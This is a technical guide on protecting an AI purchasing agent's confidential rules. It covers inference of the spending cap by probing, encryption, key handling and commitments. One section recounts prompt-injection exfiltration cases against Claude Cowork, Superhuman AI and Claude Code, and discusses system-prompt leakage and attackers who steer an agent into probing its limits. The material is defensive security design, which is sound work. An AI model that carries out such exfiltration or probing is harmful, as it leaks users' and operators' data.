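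To test whether the logs cause the visits, Pletinckx, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Vulnerable*, ran otherwise identical websites for 200 days and kept some of their certificates out of the logs. The first lookup of a published name came after 23 seconds and the first web request after 84 seconds. On IPv6, the internet's newer addressing system, the published site received about 2,700 packets and the unpublished one none.

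The unpublished site went unnoticed because nobody can try all 2^128 possible IPv6 addresses. A spending cap has perhaps a thousand plausible values, so secrecy protects it far less.

The company should treat publication as permanent. If it posts its cap by mistake in a place that bots watch, someone may have a copy within a minute. Few bots probably look for agents' rules files today, but that could change if operators start posting them at a standard address.

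Publication can also reveal how well a system is maintained. Pletinckx and colleagues used the logs to find websites still online after their certificates had expired. Of those running the Apache web server, 69% had a version with a known flaw from 2018, compared with 49% of sites with valid certificates. A public rules file that nobody has updated for two years could similarly suggest that the agent is poorly maintained.

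Even so, the researchers want to keep the logs. *Certifiably vulnerable* (2023), their summary on the blog of the internet registry APNIC, argues that the benefits outweigh the extra scanning, which never came close to overloading a server. The company can't apply this reasoning to its cap, because an extra scan does almost no harm to a well-maintained website, while a merchant that reads the cap can raise its price on every order.

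Some published bans also show people where to find what is off limits. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask search engines' crawlers to stay away from certain pages. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (RFC 9309; Koster, 2022) warns that listing a path in this file exposes it to the public. It adds that the rules do not control access, and that a site should use a real control such as a login. Yet 4.29% of the robots.txt files on desktop sites in HTTP Archive's survey list a path containing "admin" as off limits to crawlers.

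Publishing the purchasing agent's ban on sharing credentials doesn't reveal where they are kept, but publishing a rule that it must never open a folder called "payroll-2026" would show where the payroll is. The company should word its published bans in general terms and give the agent no access to the folder.

### Agents whose approved destinations were abused

Agents' allowlists have failed in similar ways. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with a user's files, can by default send web traffic only to listed domains. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes how the security firm Prompt Armor got around this limit. Anthropic's own domain was on the list, and the firm showed that an attacker could make the agent send files there for the attacker to collect later. Any file the agent could see was at risk. Keeping the list secret would not have prevented this, because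 anyone would guess that an Anthropic product can contact Anthropic.

In another case reported by Willison, a malicious email caused the assistant Superhuman AI to send an attacker the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones. The data left through docs.google.com. The product's CSP allowed images from that domain, which also hosts forms that anyone can create. Superhuman gave the problem high priority and fixed it. The company could not have hidden the rule, because browsers have to read a CSP.

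Praetorian, a security company, describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that let a researcher receive data from a user's computer without the user's consent. The agent checked destinations against its approved list too loosely. Anthropic acknowledged the report within a day and fixed the flaw soon after. Hiding the list might have delayed the discovery, but probably not for long, because people run Claude Code on their own computers and can study it there in private.

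Prompt Armor's and Praetorian's findings show that hiding an allowlist is a poor substitute for making its entries precise. Both were demonstrating weaknesses, so their findings don't show how often criminals exploit such lists. Anthropic's domain and docs.google.com each serve huge numbers of unrelated people. If merchant-b were a marketplace with thousands of sellers, the gateway should approve one seller's account, because approving the whole marketplace would be imprecise in the same way. OpenAI similarly argues that protecting agents from data leaks takes more than blocking obviously bad destinations.

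### How many answers a hidden number survives

A merchant can search for the cap by halving the range of possible values, learning at most one bit from each yes or no the agent gives. Ten answers can locate a whole-dollar cap between $1 and $1,024, which has 2^10 possible values. If the merchant correctly assumes that the cap is a multiple of $50 up to $1,000, five answers are enough.

An answer reveals a full bit only if the merchant considered both outcomes equally likely. If the merchant expects the agent to accept with probability p, the average information in the answer, in bits, is:

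H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This comes to 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.47 bits when p is 0.9. A cautious merchant that quotes only prices with a 90% chance of success therefore needs about 21 answers instead of ten, but only about two of them will be refusals, compared with about five for a merchant that halves the range each time. The company shouldn't expect the fear of losing sales to stop merchants from probing.

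A merchant also doesn't need to know the exact cap. Four answers reduce 1,024 possible values to 64, and six reduce them to 16. A merchant that knows the cap to within $16 can charge almost as much as one that knows it exactly, so the secret loses most of its value well before the tenth answer.

How long it takes to discover the cap depends on how often the agent answers. A merchant that receives one order a week needs ten weeks to get ten answers. If anyone can send the agent a quote and get a reply within a minute, the cap may stay secret for only ten minutes.

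The purchasing agent may buy immediately, buy after a delay for approval, or refuse, so each answer can reveal up to log₂(3), or 1.58 bits, compared with one bit for a yes or no. There are 523,776 ways to choose a whole-dollar approval threshold and a higher cap between $1 and $1,024. A merchant needs at least 12 answers to identify both numbers, and at most 20 if it looks for them one after the other.

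A badly written error message can reveal a hidden limit in a single answer. If the gateway rejects an order with the message "exceeds the $500 limit" and the agent passes this on, the merchant learns the exact cap.

A hidden list usually takes more attempts to discover than a hidden number. Suppose a fraudster believes that a company's three approved merchants are among 200 office suppliers. Each refusal rules out only one supplier, whereas a refused guess at a numerical limit can rule out half the remaining values. The fraudster would have to try about 150 suppliers on average to find all three, and each attempt would need a believable invoice from a different firm. It may be easier to identify the merchants by watching which delivery vans arrive at the company.

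Outsiders may have other sources, such as a carelessly made hash of the rules file or the company's records of past decisions. The cap may therefore leak sooner than one would expect from counting the agent's answers alone.

### Keeping figures out of the prompt

If the cap is in the agent's system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), an attacker may be able to get the model to repeat it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, includes this risk in its 2025 list for language model applications. The entry, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* (2025), advises operators not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. It warns that attackers who use an application will almost certainly be able to work out many of its guardrails, even if they never see the exact wording.

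OWASP gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt includes a $5,000 daily transaction limit. Attackers who learn the limit may find a way to exceed it. OWASP considers it a more serious mistake to rely on the model, rather than a separate program, to enforce the limit.

OWASP advises operators not to treat the prompt as a secret, and it also describes some internal rules as confidential. An operator can respect both points by keeping confidential figures out of the prompt. The company can store the cap at the gateway and give the agent a separate budget for each task, such as $200 for this week's paper. The agent can then plan its purchases without knowing the cap. If the prompt leaks, the merchant learns the budget for that order and can still overcharge on it, but doesn't learn the $500 cap.

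A post on the personal blog tianpan.co (2026) argues that if an operator responds to a leak by adding an instruction such as "never reveal these rules", the model becomes evasive with honest users and refuses harmless questions. The instruction also fails to stop a determined attacker, and suggests to others that the prompt contains something worth stealing.

### What it costs to slow a search

The company can send a merchant the same refusal message whether its price is over the cap or its account is not approved, and record the detailed reason in a log that only the company's staff can read. The drawback is that an honest supplier whose order fails because of a mistyped account number can't tell what to correct and has to contact the company.

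Delays are harder to disguise. If orders above $300 need a person's approval, which usually takes two hours, the company can hide the threshold by making every order wait that long, including a $20 box of pens. Having a person check a random quarter of the orders below $300 delays fewer orders, and a single delay then no longer proves that an order was above the threshold. A merchant could still find the figure by comparing many orders.

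Limits on the number of attempts mainly slow down impatient merchants. Suppose the agent stops dealing with a merchant for the rest of the month after two refusals. A merchant that halves the range each time gets about five refusals, so its search typically runs into a third month. The cautious merchant, with two refusals in 21 orders, may never reach the limit, and merchants that cooperate can split the refusals among themselves. An honest supplier whose costs have risen may reach the limit quickly, and the company then has to buy elsewhere.

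An agent can bluff by refusing some prices it can afford, but this doesn't lengthen the search much. If the agent bluffs on one affordable quote in ten, a merchant needs about 13 answers on average to find a cap between $1 and $1,024. If it bluffs on one in four, the merchant needs about 18. At that rate, the company would give up a quarter of its affordable offers, and the search would take less than twice as long as it would without bluffing.

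An alert can catch some probing, for example when a merchant's quotes for the same product rise and fall for no clear reason. If 1% of honest orders trigger the alert, a company that places 200 orders a month will get two false alarms, which somebody can easily check. A company that places 20,000 will get 200, and may start to ignore them or annoy good suppliers with questions.

Alerts should depend more on visitors' behaviour than on their identity. In the study by Kondracki and colleagues, only 4.5% of the visiting addresses appeared on any of 43 public blocklists, though many of the others may have been harmless. At least three quarters of the visitors to each type of site claimed to be ordinary web browsers, but technical traces suggested that no more than 12% were.

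The last option is to change the hidden value on a schedule. Suppose the company picks a new whole-dollar cap at random each month, between $450 and $550. A merchant needs up to seven answers to find the current cap, and with one order a week it gets only four or five before the cap changes. But once the merchant knows the range, it can charge $450 without being refused, so the changes protect at most the $100 above that. A wider range would protect more, but in months with a low cap the agent would refuse purchases that the company needs.

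Scheduled changes help only if they happen. *The Nonce-nce of Web Security* (2023) investigates sites that reuse CSP nonces, which they should use only once. The company should also avoid announcing the date of each change. Pletinckx and colleagues saw lookups surge every 60 days, when their published sites renewed their certificates.

### Signs that a rule has leaked

False information planted in the file gives the clearest warning that someone has read it. Pletinckx and colleagues planted random website names, which nobody could look up without having seen them somewhere. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, suggests listing a tempting but fake login page in robots.txt and blocking any address that visits it. Investigating first is safer, because the block could also catch a curious but harmless visitor.

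The company could add a fictitious "merchant-d" to its merchant list, with an email address the company controls. An invoice or message that uses this name would show that somebody had seen the list. If the insurer's copy and the storage host's copy have different invented names, the company can also tell which copy leaked. The gateway must refuse orders from every invented merchant, and the auditor needs to know which entries are false. This method can't detect a reader who uses only the cap.

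Other signs are less certain because they often have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes cluster just below $500 | Many products normally cost $499 | Prices that the same merchants offer other buyers |
| Orders cluster just below $300 | Staff have started to buy smaller quantities | Whether several orders add up to one larger purchase |
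| A merchant that used to get refusals no longer does | It has lowered its prices | Its prices before and after the change |
| A merchant repeats the wording of a rule | An employee explained the rule to it | The agent's conversations and staff emails |
| An invoice comes from an invented merchant | Almost none | Who had access to that copy of the file |

A rough calculation can help show whether a cluster is due to chance. Suppose 4% of quotes normally fall within $10 below the cap, and one month 12 out of 100 do. If the quotes were independent, chance would produce 12 or more in fewer than one month in a thousand. Real quotes are not fully independent, since one merchant may raise the price of 12 similar products on the same day. The result is a good reason to look at the invoices, but it doesn't prove that the cap has leaked.

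If the company concludes that the cap has leaked, it should assume every merchant knows the figure. It should find out how the figure leaked before choosing a new one, because a dishonest employee or a badly worded error message would soon reveal the new figure too. In the meantime, the price rule based on competing quotes will still limit overcharging. Staff should then review the orders placed since the first suspicious quote and ask for refunds where a merchant charged more than its usual price.

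## Encrypting the constraint document before it is stored

A merchant needs several quotes to work out the $500 cap, but a dishonest employee of the storage host can open an unencrypted rules file and read every figure at once. Application-layer encryption prevents this. The company's own program encrypts the file before sending it to the database, cloud store or ledger, so the store holds only ciphertext, which is unreadable without the key. According to InfoQ, the application's logic controls who can use the keys.

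### What disk and database encryption leave exposed

Many cloud storage services already encrypt their disks. Securosis' *Cracking the Confusion*, a guide to encrypting stored data, explains that this helps if someone steals the drives, but logged-in users and applications still receive unencrypted copies. An administrator at the host could therefore read the cap without breaking any encryption.

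Databases that decrypt automatically have a similar weakness. Montana State University's *Insecure Cryptographic Storage* describes one that decrypts card numbers for every query, so an attacker who injects a query through a flaw in a website can read all the numbers. NCC Group, a security consultancy, reports the same objection to automatic decryption in general, that it doesn't help once an attacker has the legitimate means of access.

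The table below draws partly on a comparison by Security Innovation, a software security firm. "Hidden" means that the attacker gets only ciphertext.

| Threat | Disk encryption | Database encryption | Application-layer encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief takes a drive | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| A thief copies a backup | Often readable | Usually hidden | Hidden |
| An attacker queries the running database | Readable | Often readable | Hidden |
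| The host's administrator copies the file | Readable | Often readable | Hidden |
| The operator posts the file on a public ledger | Readable | Readable | Hidden |
| An attacker controls the gateway | Readable | Readable | Readable |

The gateway has to decrypt the rules to apply them, so an attacker who controls the gateway can read the rules and ignore them. Encryption also doesn't stop a merchant from inferring the cap from the agent's answers, or the host from deleting the file.

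Securosis considers application-layer encryption the most secure choice in general, but raises the usual objection that the changes to program code are often too difficult or expensive. This matters less for one small file that a single program reads. It matters more for a platform that runs thousands of agents, which also loses the ability to query its database for, say, all agents with a cap above $1,000.

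Anyone can copy ciphertext from a public ledger, and the company can't withdraw it later. If the key leaks in five years, every version the company encrypted with it becomes readable. By then the old spending caps may be worthless, but the merchant lists could still reveal the company's suppliers. An operator that only wants a dated public record can post a salted commitment and keep the encrypted file elsewhere.

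### Encrypting version 7 step by step

The company first fixes the exact bytes of the file, because a signature covers bytes and not their meaning. If one program lists "version" before "agent" and another lists it after, a signature on the first text fails on the second. *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026) recommends a standard form of JSON that sorts the names and removes unnecessary spaces. Version 7 then becomes a single line of 221 bytes. The paper also advises against decimal fractions, which programming languages write in different ways, so a cap of $499.50 is safer written as 49,950 cents.

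The company then signs those bytes with a private key that it keeps away from the gateway. Authenticated encryption detects tampering by outsiders, but anyone who holds the encryption key can produce a new file that passes its check. Without a signature, an intruder who stole the encryption key from one gateway could write laxer rules for another. ACGP's *Audit & Privacy Controls*, part of a self-published specification for governing agents, rates policy tampering as a catastrophic threat and data theft as a major one. It lists signing as a defence against tampering.

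The signature belongs inside the encrypted file. If it were outside, anyone with the company's public key could use it to test guesses at the cap, just as they could with an unsalted hash.

The next step is to encrypt the signed file with an authenticated cipher, which hides text and also produces a tag, a short value that exposes any later change. Preuß Mattsson, in *Collision Attacks on Galois/Counter Mode (GCM)*, calls AES-GCM the most widely used cipher of this kind. The US standards agency specifies it in NIST's *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (2007). The program gives AES-GCM four inputs:

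- a new random data key, 256 bits long
- a 96-bit nonce, which here means a value that the program must never use twice with the same key
- the signed file
- associated data, which stays readable but which the tag also covers

The company uses the document's name and version number as the associated data. If someone at the storage host relabels version 6 as version 7, the tag no longer matches and decryption returns only an error. The gateway must supply the document name it expects rather than copy the name from the record. Otherwise the host could substitute another agent's complete record, with a $5,000 cap, and the tag would match.

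AES-GCM reveals the length of the text it encrypts, because in NIST's specification the ciphertext is exactly as long as the plaintext. The 221 bytes of rules and a 64-byte signature produce 285 bytes of ciphertext. Adding "merchant-d" to the list would make it 298 bytes, and raising the cap from $500 to $1,000 would make it 286. A host that compares the sizes of successive versions could tell these changes apart. The company can prevent this by padding every version to 1,024 bytes before encryption and removing the padding after decryption.

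The data key now needs protection of its own. The program sends it to a key service, which encrypts ("wraps") it under a master key, and then stores the wrapped key beside the file. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* describes this sequence, in which the master key never leaves the service. The storage host ends up with a record like this:

```
{
  "document": "purchasing-agent",
  "version": 7,
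  "master_key": "rules-2026",
  "wrapped_data_key": "(ciphertext)",
  "nonce": "(12 bytes)",
  "ciphertext": "(1,024 bytes)",
  "tag": "(16 bytes)"
}
```

When the gateway starts, it fetches the record, has the key service unwrap the data key, decrypts the file and checks the signature. It also checks that the version number inside the file matches the one outside it and is not lower than the last one it used. It applies the rules only if every check succeeds.

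A file this small doesn't need a data key. According to the consultancy Encryption Consulting, Google's key service can directly encrypt up to 64 KiB with a software key, or 8 KiB with a key held in a hardware module. But direct encryption sends the rules themselves to the key service, while envelope encryption sends only the data key. Envelope encryption also lets the company add another reader later by wrapping the same data key again.

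### How long one key lasts

NIST considers a repeated nonce almost as serious as a leaked key. If a program picks its nonces at random, NIST limits it to 2^32 encryptions with one key, or about 4.3 billion, counting every machine that uses the key. After n encryptions, the chance that some 96-bit nonce has appeared twice is roughly:

n² / 2^97

At the limit, the chance is about one in 8.6 billion. It grows with the square of n, so making ten times as many encryptions raises it a hundredfold, to one in 86 million.

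If the company saved ten new versions a day under one key, it would take more than a million years to reach the limit. At one encryption a second, the key would last 136 years, and at 1,000 a second, 50 days. A platform that stored rules for a million agents and re-encrypted each file hourly with the same key would reach the limit after 179 days, or after 45 days if it encrypted four rules in each file separately.

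There is also a limit on how much data one key should encrypt. AWS reads NIST's specification as suggesting at most 2^68 bytes per key, and applies a stricter limit itself. Even 2^32 padded rules files total only 2^42 bytes, about 4.4 terabytes, so the limit on the number of encryptions is the one that matters here.

If each version has its own data key, that key encrypts only one file. The limit on encryptions then applies to the master key, if it also uses AES-GCM with random nonces. Preuß Mattsson calculates that random 96-bit nonces reduce the cipher's security from the expected 128 bits to less than 97 when one key encrypts many texts. Someone trying to learn a spending cap would still have nowhere near the computing power for an attack on that scale.

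NIST is revising the standard. Its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (June 2026) says the agency will drop tags shorter than 96 bits, so the 128-bit tag in the example is a safe choice. NIST also proposed a wider version of the cipher with 192-bit nonces and asked whether a limit of 2^64 encryptions would be enough. Reaching that limit at 1,000 encryptions a second would take about 585 million years. NIST had not yet written a draft of the new standard at the time of the announcement.

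### One encrypted file or separate fields

Encrypting the whole file hides the number and kinds of rules it contains. If the company instead encrypts each field separately, it can give different readers different keys, so a payment processor could read the spending cap without seeing the merchant list.

Encrypting each field separately still reveals information. If the field name "max_usd_per_purchase" stays readable and its ciphertext is three bytes long, the cap must be between $100 and $999. An observer can also see which field changed and when, so a new value in the merchant field shortly after a supplier's data breach would be easy to interpret. MMP's *Security Considerations*, written for a protocol that connects networks of agents, warns that even with encrypted fields, each record's creator and its links to earlier records remain readable. In a rules file, similar details would show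 who edits the rules and how often.

An attacker may also be able to move encrypted fields around. Suppose the company encrypts the cap and the approval threshold as bare numbers with the same key. Someone who can write to the store can swap the two ciphertexts without decrypting them. The cap is then $300 and the threshold $500, so no order that passes the gateway reaches a person. The company can prevent the swap by including the field's name, the document name and the version in each field's associated data. A signature over the complete file would also expose the change, but a reader who can open only one field can't check that signature.

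Whole-file encryption is the better choice for the purchasing agent. If two groups of readers need different rules, writing two files is simpler than managing keys for every field.

### One shared key or named recipients

The company could give the gateway, the auditor and a backup system the same key. This is easy to set up, but if the rules leak, nobody can tell whose copy of the key was used. To revoke access for one of the three, the company has to replace the key and give the new one to the other two.

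The alternative is to encrypt to each recipient's public key. JSON Web Encryption (JWE), an internet standard, does this by encrypting the file once and wrapping the data key separately for each recipient. Hybrid Public Key Encryption (HPKE), a newer specification, encrypts to one public key at a time, and the company could use it to wrap the data key. JWE defines a file format that many programs can read, but some of the many algorithms it offers are poor choices. With HPKE, the developer has fewer ways to make a mistake, but the company has to define its own file format.

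Neither method can take back what a recipient has already read. If the company drops its auditor, it can leave out the auditor's public key when it wraps the key for version 8, but the auditor may still have a copy of version 7. Chapman attaches a signed statement of purpose and an optional expiry date to data that agents send each other. Receivers must obey these limits, but Chapman acknowledges that a receiver that breaks the protocol can decrypt a message and ignore its stated purpose.

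Encrypting to named recipients also protects the file on its way to them. Ordinary web encryption ends at each server that handles the traffic, and Chapman points out that a gateway, broker or hosting provider there can read the whole message. Chapman's draft uses Messaging Layer Security, a standard for encrypted group conversations that changes the group's keys whenever someone joins or leaves. This suits agents that exchange messages all day, but for a file that has three readers and changes a few times a year, wrapping the data key once for each reader is enough.

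The insurer should require a commitment to the readable text, because a ciphertext alone doesn't prove which rules were in force. With AES-GCM, someone who knows two keys can construct a single ciphertext that decrypts to a different text under each, with a valid tag both times. A dishonest company could use this to show the insurer a $500 cap while the gateway applied one of $50,000.

Encryption to named recipients is hard to reconcile with the Alignment Card, because other agents must read the card before they cooperate. Mnemom calls its protocol a transparency protocol, and its introductory documentation doesn't advise for or against encrypting cards and leaves the threat model to a separate security document. The company could publish a card with its ban on sharing credentials and keep the $500 cap in the encrypted file. It could also encrypt a fuller card to one trusted partner, but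 would then have to arrange for the partner's agent to decrypt it before the two cards can be compared.

### Where to keep the master key

A cloud key service is cheap, needs no special equipment and can log every request to use a key. The company should choose a different provider from the one that stores the file, because a provider with both the ciphertext and the master key could decrypt the rules. The main practical risk is an outage of the key service, which would prevent a restarted gateway from loading its rules.

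A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without releasing them, so an intruder cannot copy the master key. However, Ankatech, a security vendor, warns in its threat model that an attacker who controls the system in charge of the module can still make it perform any operation the system is permitted to request. Such an attacker could unwrap data keys until someone noticed. The module is most useful after the break-in, because the company can shut the intruder out without replacing the master key.

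The company can also split a key into three shares so that any two can rebuild it. No single employee can then decrypt the rules, and the key can still be rebuilt if one share is lost. If each share has an independent 1% chance of being lost in a year, the chance of losing two or more is about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single copy. But the gateway could not restart at night unless two people were available, so splitting suits a recovery key better than one in daily use.

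The fourth option is to release the data key only to attested hardware, a gateway that can show it is running an approved program in isolation. This protects the rules from the gateway server's administrator, whom the company otherwise has to trust. AGNTCY's *Security Notes* describe a software library that protects agents' secrets on disk and in memory, but its first version is not designed to protect them from a hostile operating system.

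Attested hardware still has weaknesses. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes an AI company's service for running models in such hardware, lists leaks through timing and other side effects, invasive attacks on the chip, and the visible size and timing of messages. Whoever runs the machine can also switch it off. Each new version of the gateway has a new fingerprint, so the key service will refuse it until the company approves it.

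A cloud key service from a separate provider, with a split recovery key, is probably enough for the purchasing agent. An operator whose gateway runs on a trading partner's servers has a much better reason to pay for attested hardware.

### Replacing and deleting keys

Replacing a master key is quick because the company only has to re-encrypt the data keys, not the files. This doesn't help if an intruder already has a data key, which can still decrypt old copies of the file. The company should then treat that version of the rules as public and change whatever it can.

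Destroying a key is the only practical way to delete a file that other people have copied. Deleting the wrapped data key from the main store is not enough, because backups may contain another copy that the master key can unwrap. The company could use a new master key each year and destroy the old one when it no longer needs that year's rules.

It shouldn't do this too soon, because it will need the file and the salt if a dispute forces it to open its commitment. The retention period therefore has to last as long as someone could bring a claim.

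### Repeated nonces

The US National Security Agency notes in NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-38D* (2021) that major companies have made the mistake of repeating nonces, and gives Visa as an example.

Suppose the company uses one data key for every version, and its program restarts a nonce counter at zero after a crash. Versions 7 and 8 then share a nonce. Their rules differ only in the version number and the cap, which rises from $500 to $600. AES-GCM encrypts text by combining it with a stream of bits that depends on the key and nonce, so it uses the same stream for both versions. An observer who combines the two ciphertexts cancels out the stream and sees that only two characters of the rules have changed. Because of how computers encode digits, the first digits of the two caps must be 1 and 2, 4 and 7, or 5 and 6. An observer who already knows the text of version 7 can read all the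 rules in version 8.

NIST warns that repeated nonces probably also let an attacker work out the secret value used to compute the tags. An attacker who also knows the original text can then forge a ciphertext that decrypts to any text of the same length, such as a file with a $900 cap. The company's signature would still expose the forgery, since the attacker doesn't have the signing key.

The gateway will not detect that two files were encrypted with the same key and nonce, because both decrypt normally. The program that encrypts the files should therefore compare each new nonce with the earlier ones for the same key and raise an alarm if it finds a match. NIST also requires systems to avoid repeats after a power failure, for example by saving a counter value that is always ahead of the one in use. If two machines share a key, each needs its own identifier within the nonce.

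Using a new data key for every version removes most of this risk. An Internet Research Task Force draft on usage limits allows each combination of key and nonce to be used only once in AES-GCM. An operator that can't guarantee this could use AES-SIV, described in an older Network Working Group memo. If a nonce repeats in AES-SIV, an observer learns only whether the two files and their associated data are identical.

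### An old version returns

Suppose version 6 had a cap of $2,000. An attacker who can write to the store replaces the version 7 record with a complete copy of the version 6 record. The tag and signature are both valid because the company created version 6. NIST notes that AES-GCM does not by itself prevent such replays, and suggests adding a sequence number or timestamp to the associated data.

The version number helps only if the gateway can tell which version to expect. The gateway can store the highest version number it has accepted where the host can't reach it. That fails if the attacker also restores the gateway from an old backup, or if the gateway is new and has no history. To handle both cases, the company can sign a short statement every morning that version 7 is current for the next 24 hours. If the attacker blocks these statements, the gateway can keep using outdated rules for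 at most a day before it stops.

The gateway should record the version number with every decision. If version 6 follows version 7 in the log, that is a clear sign of a replay. If the company wants to go back to the old rules, it should reissue them as version 8 so that the numbers never fall.

### A lost key

If the gateway can't decrypt the file, a badly written program may treat it as empty and let every order through. Nobody would notice until the agent bought something it shouldn't have. Blocking all orders instead makes the fault obvious within minutes, but it also lets anyone who can disrupt the key service stop the company's purchasing.

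Chapman requires an agent that can't restore the saved state of an encrypted conversation to discard that conversation and start again. The agent may not continue with part of the state. The same principle suits a rules file, since a file that has lost its merchant list but kept its cap could be worse than no file.

The company can limit the effect of an outage by having the gateway keep the last verified rules in memory until the 24-hour statement expires, and then send every order to a person. Staff should test this in advance by disconnecting a test gateway from the key service and attempting a $640 order. They should also try to decrypt a backup with the recovery key at least once a year, because otherwise no one would notice that the key was lost until they needed it.

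### Plain copies of the rules

The gateway has to hold the decrypted rules in memory, but it doesn't have to write them anywhere. In practice they may end up in a debugging log, a crash report, a cache that helps the gateway restart quickly, or a support ticket where an employee has pasted the file. Anyone who can open one of these copies can read the rules without the decryption key, and the backup system may make more copies.

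The invented merchant that the company planted in its list can help staff find these copies. A weekly search of logs, caches and tickets for "merchant-d" will find most of the complete copies of the list. It won't find a line that mentions only the cap, so staff should also search for the field name "max_usd_per_purchase".

Readers of a decision log can sometimes infer a rule even if the log doesn't include its text. Mnemom's sample log entry records whether an action required escalation and why. If the purchasing agent's log also included prices, anyone who could read it could work out the approval threshold. The sample card also includes a commitment to keep the log open to queries. The company should protect such logs as well as it protects the rules file.

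mcp-pvp's *Threat Model*, from a small open-source project, describes a tool that replaces personal data with opaque references before the data reaches the model or the logs. An operator could treat supplier names and account numbers in a similar way.

### Does the agent need to read its own rules?

An agent can't be tricked into repeating the cap if it can't read it. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The protocol therefore treats every model and agent as a potential attacker. *Agent Identity Protocol* (Arango, 2026) likewise proposes that the environment around the agent check its tool calls against a policy. In both designs, a rule can bind the agent without the agent knowing it.

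There is still a case for showing the agent the rules. In the *AgentPolicyForge* tests, putting the policy in the prompt prevented most violating calls. Without the policy, the gateway has to block many more attempts, so any gap in its checks is more likely to let a violation through. The agent also wastes effort on purchases that will fail.

For the purchasing agent, the waste is probably small. If it proposes 200 orders a month and 5% are above the cap, the gateway refuses ten. If an employee spends five minutes sorting out each one, that takes 50 minutes a month. A merchant that learns the cap could overcharge by far more than that time costs.

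If the company gives the agent a tool that checks whether a proposed order would pass, an attacker who controls the agent could use it to find the cap in ten queries, without waiting a week between them. The gateway should count these queries and limit them for each task. Refused orders also reveal the cap, but more slowly. If the agent keeps notes between tasks, they may eventually contain a good estimate of the cap, so the company should remove refused amounts from them.

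The agent can safely read the ban on sharing credentials, which the company plans to publish anyway, and a general statement that some orders need a person's approval. It doesn't need the $300 threshold, because the gateway can send an order to a reviewer without giving the agent the reason. It also doesn't need the full merchant list if a search tool shows it only products from approved sellers.

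Bargaining is harder to arrange this way because the agent must know when to walk away. A separate budget for each task also works here if the company bases it on recent prices for the product.

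## Committing to hidden rules and revealing them one at a time

Encrypting a rules file does little to help an insurer confirm, a year after a disputed order, which cap applied that day. Even if the company decrypts the file, the insurer can't tell whether someone has rewritten it since the order. The company can solve this by giving the insurer a commitment to the file, such as a salted hash, when the contract begins, so that the insurer can later check the decrypted file against it. With a little more work, the company can also reveal one rule from a signed file and keep the rest hidden.

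### How a commitment works

To commit to a document m, the company picks a random salt r and publishes the value c:

c = Commit(m, r)

To open the commitment, it reveals m and r. The insurer repeats the calculation and checks that the result is c. A commitment scheme needs two properties:

- Hiding: nobody with realistic computing power can tell from c which of two documents the company committed to, even if they wrote both documents themselves.
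- Binding: nobody with realistic computing power can find two different documents m and m′, with salts r and r′, for which Commit(m, r) = Commit(m′, r′).

The usual construction is a salted hash:

c = SHA-256(r ‖ m)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, so c is 256 bits (32 bytes) long, and ‖ means the program puts the salt directly in front of the document. For version 7, the input is 16 bytes of salt followed by 221 bytes of rules. The salt should always have the same length, because otherwise the company could later argue about where the salt ends and the document begins.

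According to *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025), an observer must not be able to work out any part of the hidden text from its hash. It should also be infeasible to find two texts with the same hash, because a company that had such a pair could publish the hash and later reveal either text.

A shortened hash does not bind the company to one rule. With a 64-bit hash, the company could generate about four billion variants of a file with a $500 cap and four billion of one with a $50,000 cap, changing only the salt each time. It would probably find one from each set with the same hash, and could then reveal either file. At ten billion hashes a second, the search would take about a second. With a full 256-bit hash, it would take more than 10^21 years.

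### Guessing the contents of an unsalted hash

Suppose the company forgets the salt and publishes a plain hash of version 7. A fraudster who knows the file's layout, perhaps because the company uses a vendor's template, has to guess only the cap, the threshold and the merchants. If the cap and the threshold are each between $1 and $1,000 and the company chose three merchants from 200 suppliers, the number of possible files is:

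1,000 × 1,000 × 1,313,400 ≈ 1.3 trillion

A fast graphics card can compute ten billion hashes a second, so the fraudster can try them all in 131 seconds. An approved merchant already knows one name on the list, which leaves 19,701 possible pairs for the other two, and its search takes two seconds. If the merchant also assumes that both figures are multiples of $50, it finishes in under a thousandth of a second.

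A deliberately slow hash doesn't help much. If each guess took a thousand times as long, the fraudster would need 36 hours instead of two minutes.

A 128-bit salt prevents the attack. Even a fraudster who guesses every rule correctly can't confirm the guess without finding the salt, and trying all 2^128 salts at the same speed would take about 10^21 years.

The salt has to stay secret until the company opens the commitment. This differs from password storage, where the salt usually sits next to the hash and mainly stops attackers from reusing work between accounts. The company can keep the salt inside the encrypted record with the rules. If the salt leaks, the two-minute attack works again on every saved copy of the hash.

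### Hashing the rules or the encrypted file

The company could instead publish a hash of the encrypted file. This hash needs no salt, since nobody can test a guess at the rules without the encryption key. But it commits the company to a particular encrypted file rather than directly to the rules.

| | Salted hash of the readable rules | Hash of the encrypted file |
|---|---|---|
| What a verifier needs | The rules and the salt | Only the encrypted file |
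| What a match shows | These are the rules the company committed to | Nobody has changed the stored file |
| After the company re-encrypts the same rules | Still matches | No longer matches |

A backup operator can use a hash of the encrypted file to check its copy every night without being able to read it. The insurer needs a hash of the unencrypted rules, because one AES-GCM ciphertext can decrypt to different rules under two keys. The company can publish both hashes if it labels them clearly.

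### Dating a commitment

A commitment doesn't show when it was made. The insurer can note the day it received c, but a court or a new insurer may want evidence from someone with no stake in the dispute. A timestamping service can sign c together with the time, or the company can post c to a public log that nobody can edit, like the certificate logs browsers rely on. Either record shows that the company had written the file by the recorded date.

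The commitment c doesn't show that the rules were in force. To declare which rules are in force, the company can add c to the statement it signs each morning about the current version, and send a copy to the insurer. If a dispute arises over an order placed on 14 March, the insurer finds that day's statement, asks the company to open the commitment and reads the cap. The insurer then knows which rules the company declared to be in force that day, but not whether the gateway applied them to the order.

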